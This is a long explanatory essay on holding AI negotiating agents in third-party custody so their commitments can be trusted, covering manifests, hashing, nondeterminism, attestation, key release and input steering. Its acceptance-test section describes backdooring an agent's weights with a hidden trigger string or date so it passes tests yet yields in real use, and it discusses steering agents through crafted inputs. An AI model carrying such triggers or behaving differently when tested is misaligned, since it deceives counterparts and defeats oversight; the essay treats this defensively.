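A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. A tiny edit changes the whole hash. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop at the end changes that to ef537f25.

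A small manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | All the weights | 7c1e90b4 |
| tokenizer.json | Tokenizer | 19d84c6f |
| instructions.txt | System instructions | b3720ea9 |
| tools.json | Tool definitions | 5f6b21d8 |
| memory.db | Starting memory and documents | e05a3f12 |
| settings.json | Sampling settings and filters | c48e07a3 |
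| runtime.img | Surrounding software and runtime | 82fd5b60 |

The conditions of use appear below the list. For example, the custodian may be allowed to run these files only for the named supplier and only until 30 June. The parties then add digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A published format already covers much of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a file that lists weights, configuration, tokenizer and data by their hashes, with one signature covering the whole list. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, recommends checking signatures each time someone uses a model.

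Suppose the principal changes "never" to "try not to" in the instructions. When the custodian recomputes the hashes, six match and the one for instructions.txt does not. If the principal also puts the new hash into the manifest, the old signature no longer verifies. But the principal can sign the altered manifest with its own key, so its signature alone can't reveal the change. The counterpart and the custodian should also sign the manifest, and each should keep a copy of the original.

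A hash does not normally reveal a file's contents, but it can if the contents are easy to guess. Suppose instructions.txt follows a known template in which the only secret is a minimum price in whole dollars, up to $1 million. The counterpart can hash all million possible versions on a laptop and see which one matches. The principal can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

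Signature methods can weaken over a long escrow term. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but wrote that the findings do not affect the "post-quantum" standards from the US standards agency NIST. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that separate research by Anthropic had just weakened the mathematics behind two of those standards, without a practical break. NIST (2026) remained confident in them and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

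Otto reports that the US National Security Agency's advice stressed the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength. A custody contract should therefore let the parties sign the same manifest again with a newer method while they still trust the old method. Signing again doesn't change any deposited file, so it isn't retuning. If the parties wait too long, they could still detect a forged manifest by comparing it with their own copies, but a forger could send the custodian false instructions.

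### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the custodian has the listed files, but the principal may be running different ones. For ordinary software, Weigl and colleagues recommend building the program from the deposited source code and comparing it with the version the customer received. A delegate's counterpart, however, receives only messages. Proving that a message came from particular weights is harder and depends on the machines running them.

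A hash also carries no information about behaviour. If a delegate is deposited with a hidden instruction to give way, its hash will still match at every check.

Finally, the delegate may rely on services that nobody can deposit. Suppose a supplier's delegate has promised to charge cost plus 8 per cent, and looks up the cost in the supplier's own database. If the true cost is $100, the price should be $108. If the supplier enters $110 instead, the price rises to $118.80, and every hash still matches. The contract could require a cost index from an independent publisher, or limit how much the recorded cost can change. An AI model hosted by another company is harder to deal with, because that company can change it without telling anyone. If the delegate needs such a model, the manifest should at least name it as a risk.

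### Why the same delegate can give different answers

A language model scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring higher scores. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the top score. A *seed* is a starting number that makes the random choices repeatable. Both *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) point out that temperature zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee the same answer every time.

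One reason is that computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. When "accept" and "reject" have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which one the agent chooses.

The order of the additions often changes because of other people's requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it groups the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a model can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still answer the same request differently in another batch. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that varying server load is the primary reason nearly all hosted model services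 are unpredictable.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells a code-editing model, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service diverged at only a small number of token positions. The two findings are compatible, since one different token can change the rest of a long answer.

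A custodian can remove most of this variation if it accepts some computing overhead. Calculating with more digits helps but does not guarantee identical outputs, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A more complete solution is to rewrite the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, so that batch size no longer affects the results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems of this kind that give bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs. Morph puts the overhead at about 34 per cent. Without such kernels, an examiner can't treat one changed answer as proof of tampering and has to compare many answers.

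Because the delegate's answers vary, the principal can also cheat without editing anything, by running the delegate repeatedly and sending only the answer it likes. Suppose the incumbent's delegate in the entry game fights 95 per cent of the time. If the incumbent runs it once, the chance that it accommodates is 5 per cent, far below the one-third threshold. If the incumbent can run it eight times, the chance of at least one accommodating answer is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, and the entrant should enter. The contract should therefore allow only one run per message, with a seed that the principal can't choose.

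### From inventory to rehearsal

Escrow firms offer several levels of verification. Weigl and colleagues summarise a European guideline that defines three. Standard verification includes checking that the data is readable and complete. Full verification includes compiling the program and testing that it works, and bespoke verification adds whatever tests the parties agree on. Some firms also compare the compiled deposit with the customer's copy or simulate a release.

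Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reports that 66 per cent of technology escrow deposits were incomplete, somewhat below the figure in the firm's FAQ, and that 92 per cent needed further input from programmers. It is a press release promoting verification, a service Iron Mountain sold. Both figures come from the firm's own statistics, not from the survey of 174 business and technology leaders in the title, and the release does not define "incomplete". The figures are good evidence that deposits often have gaps, but they are a weak guide to how serious those gaps are.

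For a delegate, the 92 per cent figure would be more worrying. If the custodian needs the principal's programmers to get the delegate running, those programmers have an opportunity to alter it. The custodian should therefore do a trial run before the commitment begins, using only what is in the deposit.

The levels could be adapted for a delegate as follows:

| Check | What the custodian does | What it can miss |
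|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compares the files and their hashes with the manifest | Files that are present but do not work together |
| Assembly | Builds the software on a clean machine and loads the weights | A delegate that runs but is not the one the principal described |
| Replay | Repeats recorded conversations and compares the answers | Behaviour in situations that nobody recorded |
| Acceptance test | Tries new situations that matter to the counterpart | Rare or deliberately hidden behaviour |

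The custodian can rebuild the delegate's software from source code, but not its weights. Recreating the weights would mean repeating the training, which is expensive and would be unlikely to produce exactly the same numbers. The custodian therefore has to accept the weights as deposited and test them by running them.

Weigl and colleagues built a tool that automates part of the checking for ordinary software. It builds the deposited program, compares the result with the released version, and searches for calls to outside services. It also checks licences, measures how readable the code and comments are, and looks up the hashes of ready-made components in public databases. A component that isn't in the databases deserves a closer look, because a developer could use it to hide part of the program.

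The tool was tested on aTunes, an open-source music player with 81,915 lines of code. With the right compiler version, and ignoring details such as build times, the rebuilt files matched the released ones, except that files for systems other than Linux were missing. The tool listed five components as unknown, all used for installation. It also flagged 71 files that seemed to call web services, although the player could work without those services. It wrongly reported Hungarian comments in four files whose comments were all in English.

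A delegate's custodian could use the build, comparison and outside-call checks almost unchanged. It has little need for the readability measures, which are meant to help a customer maintain the code later. The search for unknown components would help with the surrounding software, but the weights are in effect one enormous component whose workings nobody can read directly.

### Domain names: an escrow that runs every week

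Routine checking is possible on a large scale. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires the registrars that sell them to deposit their customer records with an escrow agent, so that the records survive if a registrar fails. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires every registrar to make a full deposit once a week. Registrars with at least 100,000 registration-years of business in a quarter must also deposit newly added names on the other days.

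The registrar computes a SHA-256 hash for each file and lists the hashes in a separate text file. It then compresses the data, encrypts it with the escrow agent's public key and signs it with its own private key. The escrow agent checks the signature and the hashes, then examines each record for missing fields, duplicate names, badly formed email addresses and similar faults. If any record is faulty, the whole deposit fails. The escrow agent must tell ICANN within 24 hours whether a deposit was valid, failed or missing, and work with the registrar to resolve any problem. If ICANN sends a signed request for the data, the escrow agent must release it within 24 hours, unless the law requires further notice.

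A delegate's custodian should name the exact file that fails a check, or an honest principal will struggle to correct a mistake. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification and Error Reporting* gives each kind of fault a code, such as 2002 for a hash that does not match its file. When the escrow agent NCC, formerly part of Iron Mountain, introduced more thorough checks in 2022, registrars complained that its notices didn't identify the faulty records. ICANN extended the grace period for fixing errors until further notice, and NCC returned to its earlier format.

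Most of these record checks concern form. An invented customer with a well-formed email address could pass them, and a delegate could likewise have all its files in order and still not behave as declared. The weekly schedule suits a delegate less well, because registrars deposit every week to keep up with changing data. A delegate's deposit stays the same, and its custodian should repeat the checks on it.

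### Microorganisms: deposits that can die

Patent law offers a closer model for testing whether a deposit still works. An inventor normally has to describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, but a written description may not be enough for a new microorganism. WIPO's *Budapest Treaty on the International Recognition of the Deposit of Microorganisms* (1977) lets the inventor deposit a sample with one recognised institution, and every member state that allows or requires such deposits must accept that deposit. The institution must be impartial, keep the required secrecy, and test whether the sample is still alive.

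If the institution can no longer supply the microorganism, it must promptly tell the depositor why. The treaty then gives the depositor a right, but not a duty, to replace it. The new sample comes with a signed statement that it is the same organism. The replacement keeps the original deposit date if it arrives within three months of the notice and all earlier reports on the first sample's viability were positive.

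Under WIPO's *Regulations Under the Budapest Treaty* (2023), the depositor must promise not to withdraw the sample during the required storage period and must explain how to grow it, store it and test its viability. A delegate's deposit should come with similar instructions, including recorded conversations for the replay check.

Stored files can also become unusable. A disk may fail, or the custodian may no longer have hardware that can run the old software. A hash check reveals the first problem but not the second, so the custodian should start the delegate from the stored copy at regular intervals. Replacing a damaged file is easier than replacing a microorganism, because a matching hash shows that the new copy is identical to the original. The principal should have a duty to replace an unusable deposit, not only a right, because a principal that regretted its commitment could otherwise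 choose not to replace it.

### Proving that the files still exist

A *proof of retrievability* lets the counterpart check that the custodian still has the deposit without receiving a copy. Someone first divides the files into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block. At each check, the counterpart picks blocks at random, and the custodian has to return a value computed from those blocks and their tags. The custodian can't predict which blocks will be picked. If the counterpart asked only for the hash, the custodian could keep the hash and delete the files. The scheme can be designed so that the returned value reveals nothing about the weights.

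A small random sample of blocks is enough to detect a substantial loss. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, the chance that *n* random picks include none of the missing blocks is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent missing, 300 picks detect the loss about 95 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The check can miss smaller losses, so these schemes also store some redundant data that lets the custodian reconstruct a few missing blocks.

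A principal that refuses to let a copy leave its premises could use the same method to prove that it still has the weights. This lowers the risk of theft because it creates no new copy. But a principal could register a file of zeros, keep it, and pass every check. An independent party therefore has to load the file at the start, confirm that it is the working delegate, and certify its hash. Even then, the proof shows only that the principal has kept the file, not that the principal is using it.

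### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test should show the counterpart whether the delegate follows its declared rules without revealing the principal's secrets. This is easy in the entry game because the incumbent wants the entrant to see that the delegate will fight. It is harder for a supplier whose delegate has a secret minimum price. If that price is a whole number of dollars below $1 million, a buyer that can freely test offers will find it in 20 attempts by halving the remaining range each time.

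One solution is to test the delegate with a dummy price. The buyer can try as many offers as it likes and see whether the delegate keeps its promises, for example to treat all buyers alike. An independent examiner confirms that the real configuration differs from the tested one only in the price. The examiner also runs some tests with the real price and tells the buyer only whether the delegate passed. The buyer can see the manifest, the test scenarios and the examiner's report, but not the weights or the real instructions. Any later change to the delegate requires new tests.

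Such tests are good at finding common faults. If a delegate breaks its rules once in 1,000 conversations, it has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 independent tests. Passing all 3,000 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble the real negotiation.

A principal that wants to cheat will make sure that the tests don't reveal the cheating. It could train the delegate to give way only when a message contains a particular string of 12 letters and digits. There are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ such strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 150,000 years. An examiner might notice the trigger in written instructions but would be far less likely to find it in the weights. The trigger could also be a date after the tests end, or anything else that distinguishes a real counterpart from a tester.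 The custodian can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by controlling the clock the delegate sees and mixing test messages with real ones.

Limiting what the delegate can receive can make it possible to test every input. Suppose the delegate answers a single offer on a form with a price from 1 to 1,000 and a quantity from 1 to 100. There are only 100,000 possible offers, so a custodian testing one per second can try them all in about 28 hours. If the delegate always gives the same answer to the same form, no trigger can remain hidden in it. But this works only for very simple negotiations. Three successive offers allow 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and complete testing is impossible if the parties negotiate in free text.

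## Running the delegate on the custodian's machines

Even when a deposit passes every check, the counterpart can't tell from it which agent wrote a given message. Suppose a supplier leaves its delegate in passive escrow and then writes to a buyer, in the delegate's name, that $110 is its final price. The message could have come from the deposited delegate, a tougher version of it, or a sales manager. An examiner could later run the stored copy on the same inputs, but the record of those inputs comes from the supplier. And if the copy answers $110 in one run out of five, the result doesn't show whether the supplier cheated.

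A custodian that runs the delegate on its own machines knows where each message came from. Cryptographic or hardware proof that an answer came from particular weights could support the custodian's claim, but somebody would still have to control what the delegate reads.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the buyer has built a factory that needs the supplier's valves. To persuade the buyer to build it, the supplier promised that its delegate would accept any offer at least 20 per cent above cost. Each valve costs the supplier $80, so the delegate should accept $96 or more. The buyer, who doesn't know the supplier's cost, offers $100.

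The custodian has already copied the deposited files to a machine that the supplier can't log in to, recomputed their hashes, and started the delegate only after every hash matched the manifest. Both sides have received a signed statement of the result.

Next, the buyer sends its offer, and the supplier sends its cost, encrypted so that only the custodian's machine can read it. The custodian numbers and dates each message, then combines the deposited instructions, the delegate's memory and the new messages into the text that the model will read.

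It matters who writes the requests to the delegate, because a language model usually retains nothing between them. Slack (2025), the workplace messaging company, describes using models in this "stateless" way, with all the necessary context in every request. If the supplier wrote the requests, it could change the delegate's instructions each time without changing the weights.

The custodian runs the delegate once. To stop anyone from picking a convenient seed, the supplier and the buyer each choose a secret random number before the talks and exchange hashes of the numbers. They then give the numbers to the custodian, which uses both numbers and each message's place in the sequence to compute the seed for that message. An examiner can repeat the computation later.

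The delegate accepts the $100. The custodian signs this answer together with the message number, the hash of the manifest, and a hash of everything the delegate read. The buyer can check that the acceptance belongs to this offer and this delegate, and can ignore any message without such a signature. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif has proposed a standard way to sign weights and outputs. The draft specifies ECDSA P-256 for signing weights, which isn't a post-quantum method, so a long-term commitment would need a second, post-quantum signature.

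Finally, the custodian records the inputs, the seed and the answer in a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. The supplier and the buyer each keep the latest hash. The supplier's cost stays encrypted in the log, and only an examiner can decrypt it.

| Step | Principal | Counterpart | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the deposit | Sees that the hashes match; can change nothing | Sees that the hashes match; can change nothing | Can read the files and could load different ones |
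| Receive inputs | Writes its own messages and sees the offer | Writes the offer; sees that the principal sent something, but not what | Can read all messages and could drop, delay or alter them |
| Run the delegate | Sees and changes nothing | Sees and changes nothing | Could run it several times and keep one answer |
| Sign the output | Sees the answer when the counterpart does | Sees the answer and checks the signature | Could sign a false answer |
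| Keep the log | Can read its own messages and the shared ones | Can read its own messages and the shared ones | Could withhold the log, but not rewrite it unnoticed |

The principal must not be able to see the answer early and hold it back, because that would give the principal a veto over its own delegate.

The custodian has far more power than either party. An examiner can replay the log to check what the custodian did, and hardware can limit what the custodian can do.

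### Keeping the operator out

*Confidential computing* protects a program and its data while the program is running, so that even the computer's operators can't read them. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has started, which is called *attestation*.

In November 2026, *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) described a small service that shows how an outsider can use this. Users of sol pbc's journal app can send work to an AI model in the cloud. Before sending anything, the user's device asks the cloud machine for signed evidence from its AMD processor, virtual security chip and Nvidia GPU. The device compares this evidence with values built into the open-source app, and sends nothing if any check fails. The company can't change the accepted values without visibly releasing a new version to everyone.

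A buyer's software could check a custodian's machine in the same way, using values from the signed manifest. The check would identify the software on the machine, but someone has to read that software to know what it does. This may be why the AI company Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its Model Vault service. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), independent auditors could then confirm that the software doesn't log or leak customers' data.

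### Bedrock: weights on machines their owner cannot enter

Companies already hand valuable weights to a third party that runs them. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives customers access to models from many developers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer's models, which the developer can't access. An answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, quotes documentation that called these "escrow" accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says that Anthropic staff have no access to the machines that run its Claude models there.

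AWS also says it keeps its own staff out. According to its *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, operators have no way to sign in to Mantle, the system that runs models on Bedrock. Mantle lacks the usual remote login tools and runs only software updates that AWS has signed. Attestation covers the parts that handle weights and prompts. However, under terms dating from June 2026, AWS stores prompts and answers for some newer models and may review them.

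These claims are backed by more than a promise, though most of the evidence comes from AWS. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists several pieces of evidence about the hardware and software beneath services like Bedrock. AWS has written the limits on operator access into its service terms, the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023, and AWS has produced 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that its software keeps virtual machines isolated from each other. But the review is about two years older than Mantle, and the proof concerns isolation, so it can't show that AWS loaded the right model.

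### Slack's escrow arrangement

Slack used a similar arrangement from mid-2023, with AWS acting as what Slack calls the "trusted broker" between it and a model developer. Slack wanted a leading model but would not send its customers' messages to the developer, and developers of such models don't like to give customers their weights. The model therefore ran on SageMaker, an AWS service for hosting models, inside an "escrow VPC" (virtual private cloud), a closed-off part of AWS's network. This kept Slack from accessing the weights and the developer from accessing the messages.

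The arrangement protected both secrets but was expensive to operate. A later engineering post by Slack lists the difficulties, and Slack's engineers gave more figures in a December 2025 talk. The talk's automatic transcript, posted by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, may contain small errors.

| Difficulty | What Slack reported | What it would mean for a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scaling | Adding capacity could take more than an hour | Matters mainly when a machine fails during talks |
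| Scarce GPUs | Getting more took weeks | The custodian should reserve machines before the term starts |
| Idle capacity | Slack paid for its peak needs for most of the day | Probably worse, because one negotiation keeps a machine busy for only minutes a day |
| Late models | New versions arrived weeks or months after they reached Bedrock | No loss, because the delegate is frozen |

Slack moved to Bedrock in 2024 and later switched to pay-as-you-go capacity. Its engineers put the savings at more than 90 per cent, or over $20 million, even though use of its AI features was growing quickly. They did not say over what period. Slack was also moving some tasks to cheaper models, so the move away from dedicated hosting may not account for all of the savings.

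Machines sit idle when they are sized for peak demand and demand falls. InfoQ's *Slack Outlines Four-Phase Journey to a Multi-Cloud AI Serving Platform* reports that demand could vary tenfold between busy and quiet periods. If demand is at its peak for eight hours a day and at a tenth of the peak for the other sixteen, these machines do 40 per cent of the work they could.

### Secrecy is a different promise

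Bedrock and the escrow VPC stop a developer from reading a customer's data and a customer from copying a developer's weights. Neither guarantees to an outsider that the same agent will answer tomorrow. AWS's signature rule ensures that Mantle runs only software that AWS has approved, but AWS can approve new software at any time. On Bedrock, the customer chooses the model and writes the instructions in each request, so a supplier that ran its negotiator there could change it by editing one line, and AWS would have no duty to tell the buyer.

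Slack's current system shows that an ordinary service can be very different from custody. If one model becomes slow or unreliable, the system automatically sends the request to another without users noticing, which Slack considers a benefit. If a delegate ran on such a system, its model could be secretly replaced. Slack also disliked having to commit to some Bedrock capacity for one to six months, because it often kept using an older model until the commitment ended, but a delegate's counterpart would welcome that delay in changing models.

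A custodian could still build its service on Bedrock or a similar platform. It would have to hold the account itself, fix the model and the instructions, and accept a contractual duty to the counterpart. It would also have to turn off any automatic switching to another model. If the delegate becomes unavailable, the custodian should report the failure to both sides and wait until it can run the same delegate again.

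### Releasing a key under agreed conditions

If a principal won't hand over readable weights, key custody lets the delegate run on someone else's machine, or even the principal's own, once the software running on that machine has been verified. *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft security post, also stresses verifying a system before trusting it with models or credentials.

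The most detailed published design is the Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026 by OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that OPAQUE designed it for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. It calls the developer the "builder". OPAQUE's Imran Siddique gives a fuller account in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The process works as follows:

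1. The builder encrypts the weights. The builder and the custodian both sign a manifest that identifies the weights, the approved software and the hardware evidence a machine must supply.
2. A machine that wants to run the model asks the custodian's key service for a challenge, which is a value that works only once.
3. The machine's processor signs a report containing the challenge, a temporary public key and a *measurement*, which identifies the software the machine has loaded. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
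4. The key service checks the signatures and certificates, whether the evidence is fresh, whether anyone has revoked the approval, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
5. If everything is in order, the key service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine.
6. The machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop answering and erase the key.

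The single-use challenge stops a machine from reusing an old report. The temporary key stops a machine from presenting another machine's report as its own, because only the machine that made the report can open the reply. The custodian can also withdraw access if the agreed conditions change.

Siddique ran a small example with two requests. The key service released the key when a request reported the approved measurement, and refused when a request reported a modified version of the software, whose measurement was not on the list. The service accepted only a manifest fixed in advance, so nobody could get the key by presenting a different one with valid signatures. This is the same precaution as having the counterpart and custodian keep their own copies of a delegate's manifest.

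Siddique told Pogorelec that the design "protects the model from the customer". A delegate's counterpart needs protection from the builder, so several details would have to change. The counterpart should also sign the manifest, or the builder and the custodian could approve new software without the counterpart's agreement. The approved software should contain the delegate's instructions and settings and reject any others. Siddique warns that a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. The approved program could pass every check and still have a function that exports the weights or lets the operator add instructions.

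A principal that runs the delegate on its own machine can get out of the arrangement by blocking renewal of the delegate's authorisation. In the entry game, the incumbent can unplug the network cable when the entrant arrives, wait for the authorisation to lapse, and then accommodate the entrant. The contract could treat a lapse as a breach and impose a penalty larger than the 2 units the incumbent would gain, but it would be simpler to put the machine in the custodian's building.

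### What the 91 tests cover

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the design, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, custody while the model is running, and the record of which models derive from which. The reference software passes all of them.

The tests check the software's logic using invented hardware evidence, including synthetic certificates, and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public demonstration runs the key service and the model's side in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder key and no real weights. Siddique notes that the program's record of erasing a key doesn't prove that the key is gone from a real machine's memory. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. That evidence is more relevant, but a custodian would need to repeat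 the test on the machines it plans to use.

Physical attacks set a harder limit on attestation, which depends on secret keys inside the chips. Pogorelec points out that an attacker who extracts a chip's key can produce signatures that look the same as the chip's own. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. A principal that keeps the machine on its own premises has the time and privacy to attempt such an attack, and a strong motive if the delegate is making a costly threat. This is another reason to keep the machine somewhere neither party can enter, even if the design is meant to work anywhere.

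### Steering the delegate through its inputs

Even if the custodian does everything correctly and nobody touches the weights or the instructions, the principal can still influence the delegate through the messages it sends. A delegate needs private facts and goals to be useful, such as costs, stock levels and deadlines. But the supplier might write, "We have more orders than we can fill and would happily lose this one." A delegate with some freedom to judge offers will probably bargain harder after reading that, whether or not it is true. The supplier could even steer it without lying, by choosing which true statements to send.

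The wording and layout of a message can change how a delegate behaves, even when its weights and the underlying facts stay the same. Slack's engineers reported that changing how they arranged the content sent to a model improved factual accuracy by 5 per cent and the accuracy with which it credited statements to users by 6 per cent. They were trying to improve answers about workplace messages, so the result doesn't measure how much a principal could shift a negotiation this way.

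A contract can restrict the principal's messages in several ways, and each makes the delegate less useful.

| Restriction | How it helps | What the principal loses |
|---|---|---|
| A form with fixed fields | Leaves no room for arguments or hidden instructions | The delegate can't learn about anything the form omits |
| A log that an examiner can open | Makes steering risky if a dispute follows | Sensitive facts stay on record, so the principal may share fewer of them |
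| Messages only at fixed times | Prevents a quick reaction to the counterpart's move | The delegate works with old information |
| No messages after talks begin | Prevents all later steering by message | The delegate can't respond to a strike or a jump in costs |

A form is much safer than free text because it can carry less information. A single field for a price in whole dollars, up to $1 million, allows about a million messages, or 20 bits. The 12-character trigger from the acceptance tests needs about 62 bits and wouldn't fit, but a supplier who can send a new price every day could spell it out in four days. A shorter trigger, such as any price ending in 7, fits in a single price. The custodian can limit the number of messages and round each price to the nearest $1,000. The rounding leaves about a thousand possible messages, few enough to test them all, but it would be far too coarse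 for a supplier of $100 valves.

A form doesn't stop the supplier from reporting a false cost, which would steer the delegate just as a false entry in the supplier's database would. The parties could let a supplier that has made a promise lower its reported cost during the talks but not raise it. This protects the buyer after it has built the factory, but the supplier has to bear any real increase in costs unless the contract links the figure to an independent index.

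Logging deters steering only if an examiner can recognise steering in the logs. An examiner can fairly easily detect false cost figures by checking invoices, but will find it much harder to show that a true but one-sided message was an attempt to retune the delegate. A contract that allows free text should therefore state in advance which subjects it may cover. The custodian could use another AI model to block messages that look like instructions, but that model would let through a fact chosen for its effect on the delegate.

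The best choice depends on how much information the delegate needs. In the entry game, it needs to be told only whether the entrant has entered, and the custodian can find that out for itself, so the incumbent should have no channel to the delegate. The valve supplier's delegate needs one number, which fits on a form. A delegate that negotiates a merger needs pages of confidential analysis, so the counterpart would have to accept a good deal of possible steering or do without such a delegate.

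Counterparts can also try to steer the delegate. A buyer might falsely claim that the supplier has authorised a lower price. The custodian should mark each message with its true sender, and a form for offers helps here too.

### What hosting costs

The cost of the computers depends mainly on the size of the model and how long it has to be available. A large model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 400 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fill five of them. A standard server with eight H100s therefore has 240 gigabytes left for conversations and other working data.

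GPU prices vary widely. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $8,000 for a two-week negotiation and $210,000 for a year. Since the custodian can't switch to another model during a failure, it may want an identical server in a second building, which would double the cost. Software that makes the model's answers repeatable also slows the server, by about a third according to Morph's figure.

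Most of that money would pay for idle time. If the delegate answers 100 messages a day and spends 30 seconds on each, it works for 50 minutes and the server is idle for more than 96 per cent of the day. The parties could agree to negotiate in a one-hour session each day. Loading 400 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes a little over three minutes, so one server could host twenty delegates in turn, and each delegate's share of the two-week bill would fall to about $400. The custodian would have to clear the machine's memory between sessions.

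Using a model that a cloud company already runs for many customers can be cheaper still. If the delegate reads 20,000 tokens for each of the 100 messages, it reads 2 million tokens a day, which Anthropic's documentation gives as a customer's default limit for one minute on Bedrock. Keeping the work in a single AWS region, which the parties might want for legal reasons, adds 10 per cent to the price. But a shared model works only if the cloud company offers the exact model the delegate uses and will agree to keep it unchanged for the whole term.

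A model needs its own hosting if the principal has trained it further. Before Salesforce used Amazon Bedrock's import feature, it often needed several weeks to put custom models into service, partly because GPUs were hard to get, according to its *How Amazon Bedrock CMI cut AI model onboarding time*. A custodian should therefore begin preparing well before the commitment starts.

Security costs are harder to estimate, and for a small custodian they could easily exceed the cost of the computers. The custodian needs people to review the software, guard the signing keys and watch for intrusions at all hours. It must also hire outside auditors and keep its logs until the last claim has expired. Few custodians could afford to produce anything like AWS's 330,000 lines of proof. They can get some of the benefit by renting AWS's computing service, which offers its attestation tools to all customers,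 but the buyer and the supplier must then trust AWS as well as the custodian.

These costs would be minor for a buyer with a factory at stake, but for a $500 order, even a shared server would cost nearly as much as the goods.

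## Withdrawal and copies: what arms-control custody can and cannot teach

Hosted custody keeps a delegate out of its principal's reach for the whole term. States and armies that put weapons under outside supervision have sometimes accepted only looser terms, under which they keep the right to take the weapons back but cannot do so quickly or in secret. A principal nervous about giving up its delegate might also prefer such terms.

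### Turner's strategic escrow

In 1997 Stansfield Turner, an American admiral who had directed the CIA, proposed "strategic escrow" for nuclear weapons. *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie* suggested that the United States take perhaps 1,000 warheads off their launchers and store them some distance away. Russian observers at each site would count the warheads going in, watch for any movement and hold surprise inventories. They could also check that nobody had put other warheads on the empty launchers. Turner hoped Russia would follow, as Mikhail Gorbachev had in 1991 when President Bush withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons. If both sides continued, each could soon be down to about 1,000 ready warheads, and later, with the other nuclear powers, to none.

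The observers could not stop a withdrawal. In *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, Turner (2001) told an audience that the plan carried no risk for the United States because it could take the warheads back if it needed them. But in *A New Nuclear Triad*, Turner (1998) had explained that the observers would give warning, which might allow diplomacy to start, and that reassembling the weapons would probably take three to four days, a delay he called a "fire break".

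Distance accounts for little of the delay. Turner wanted the warheads at least 300 miles from their launchers, but a truck at 50 miles an hour covers that in six hours. Loading and remounting would take most of the time, so one warhead could presumably be ready well before a thousand. This weakens the plan because Turner also believed that the threat of a single nuclear explosion on American soil was enough to deter the United States.

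Turner conceded that a state could in theory store elaborate fakes, though he expected new instruments to detect them. No nuclear power has adopted his plan, but United Nations monitors have applied much the same principle to rifles.

### Nepal: the owner keeps the key

In November 2006, Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels ended a civil war that had begun in 1996. The rebels moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones. They locked their weapons in containers at the main camps under the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006, reproduced in the PA-X peace-agreement database). The UN supplied a single lock for each container, and the camp's Maoist commander kept the key.

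The UN relied on seeing what the commander did with it. UN staff watched the containers through a camera day and night, and a device on each door recorded every opening. If anyone opened a door without first switching off the alarm, sirens sounded in both the UN office and the commander's. Monitors also made surprise inspections.

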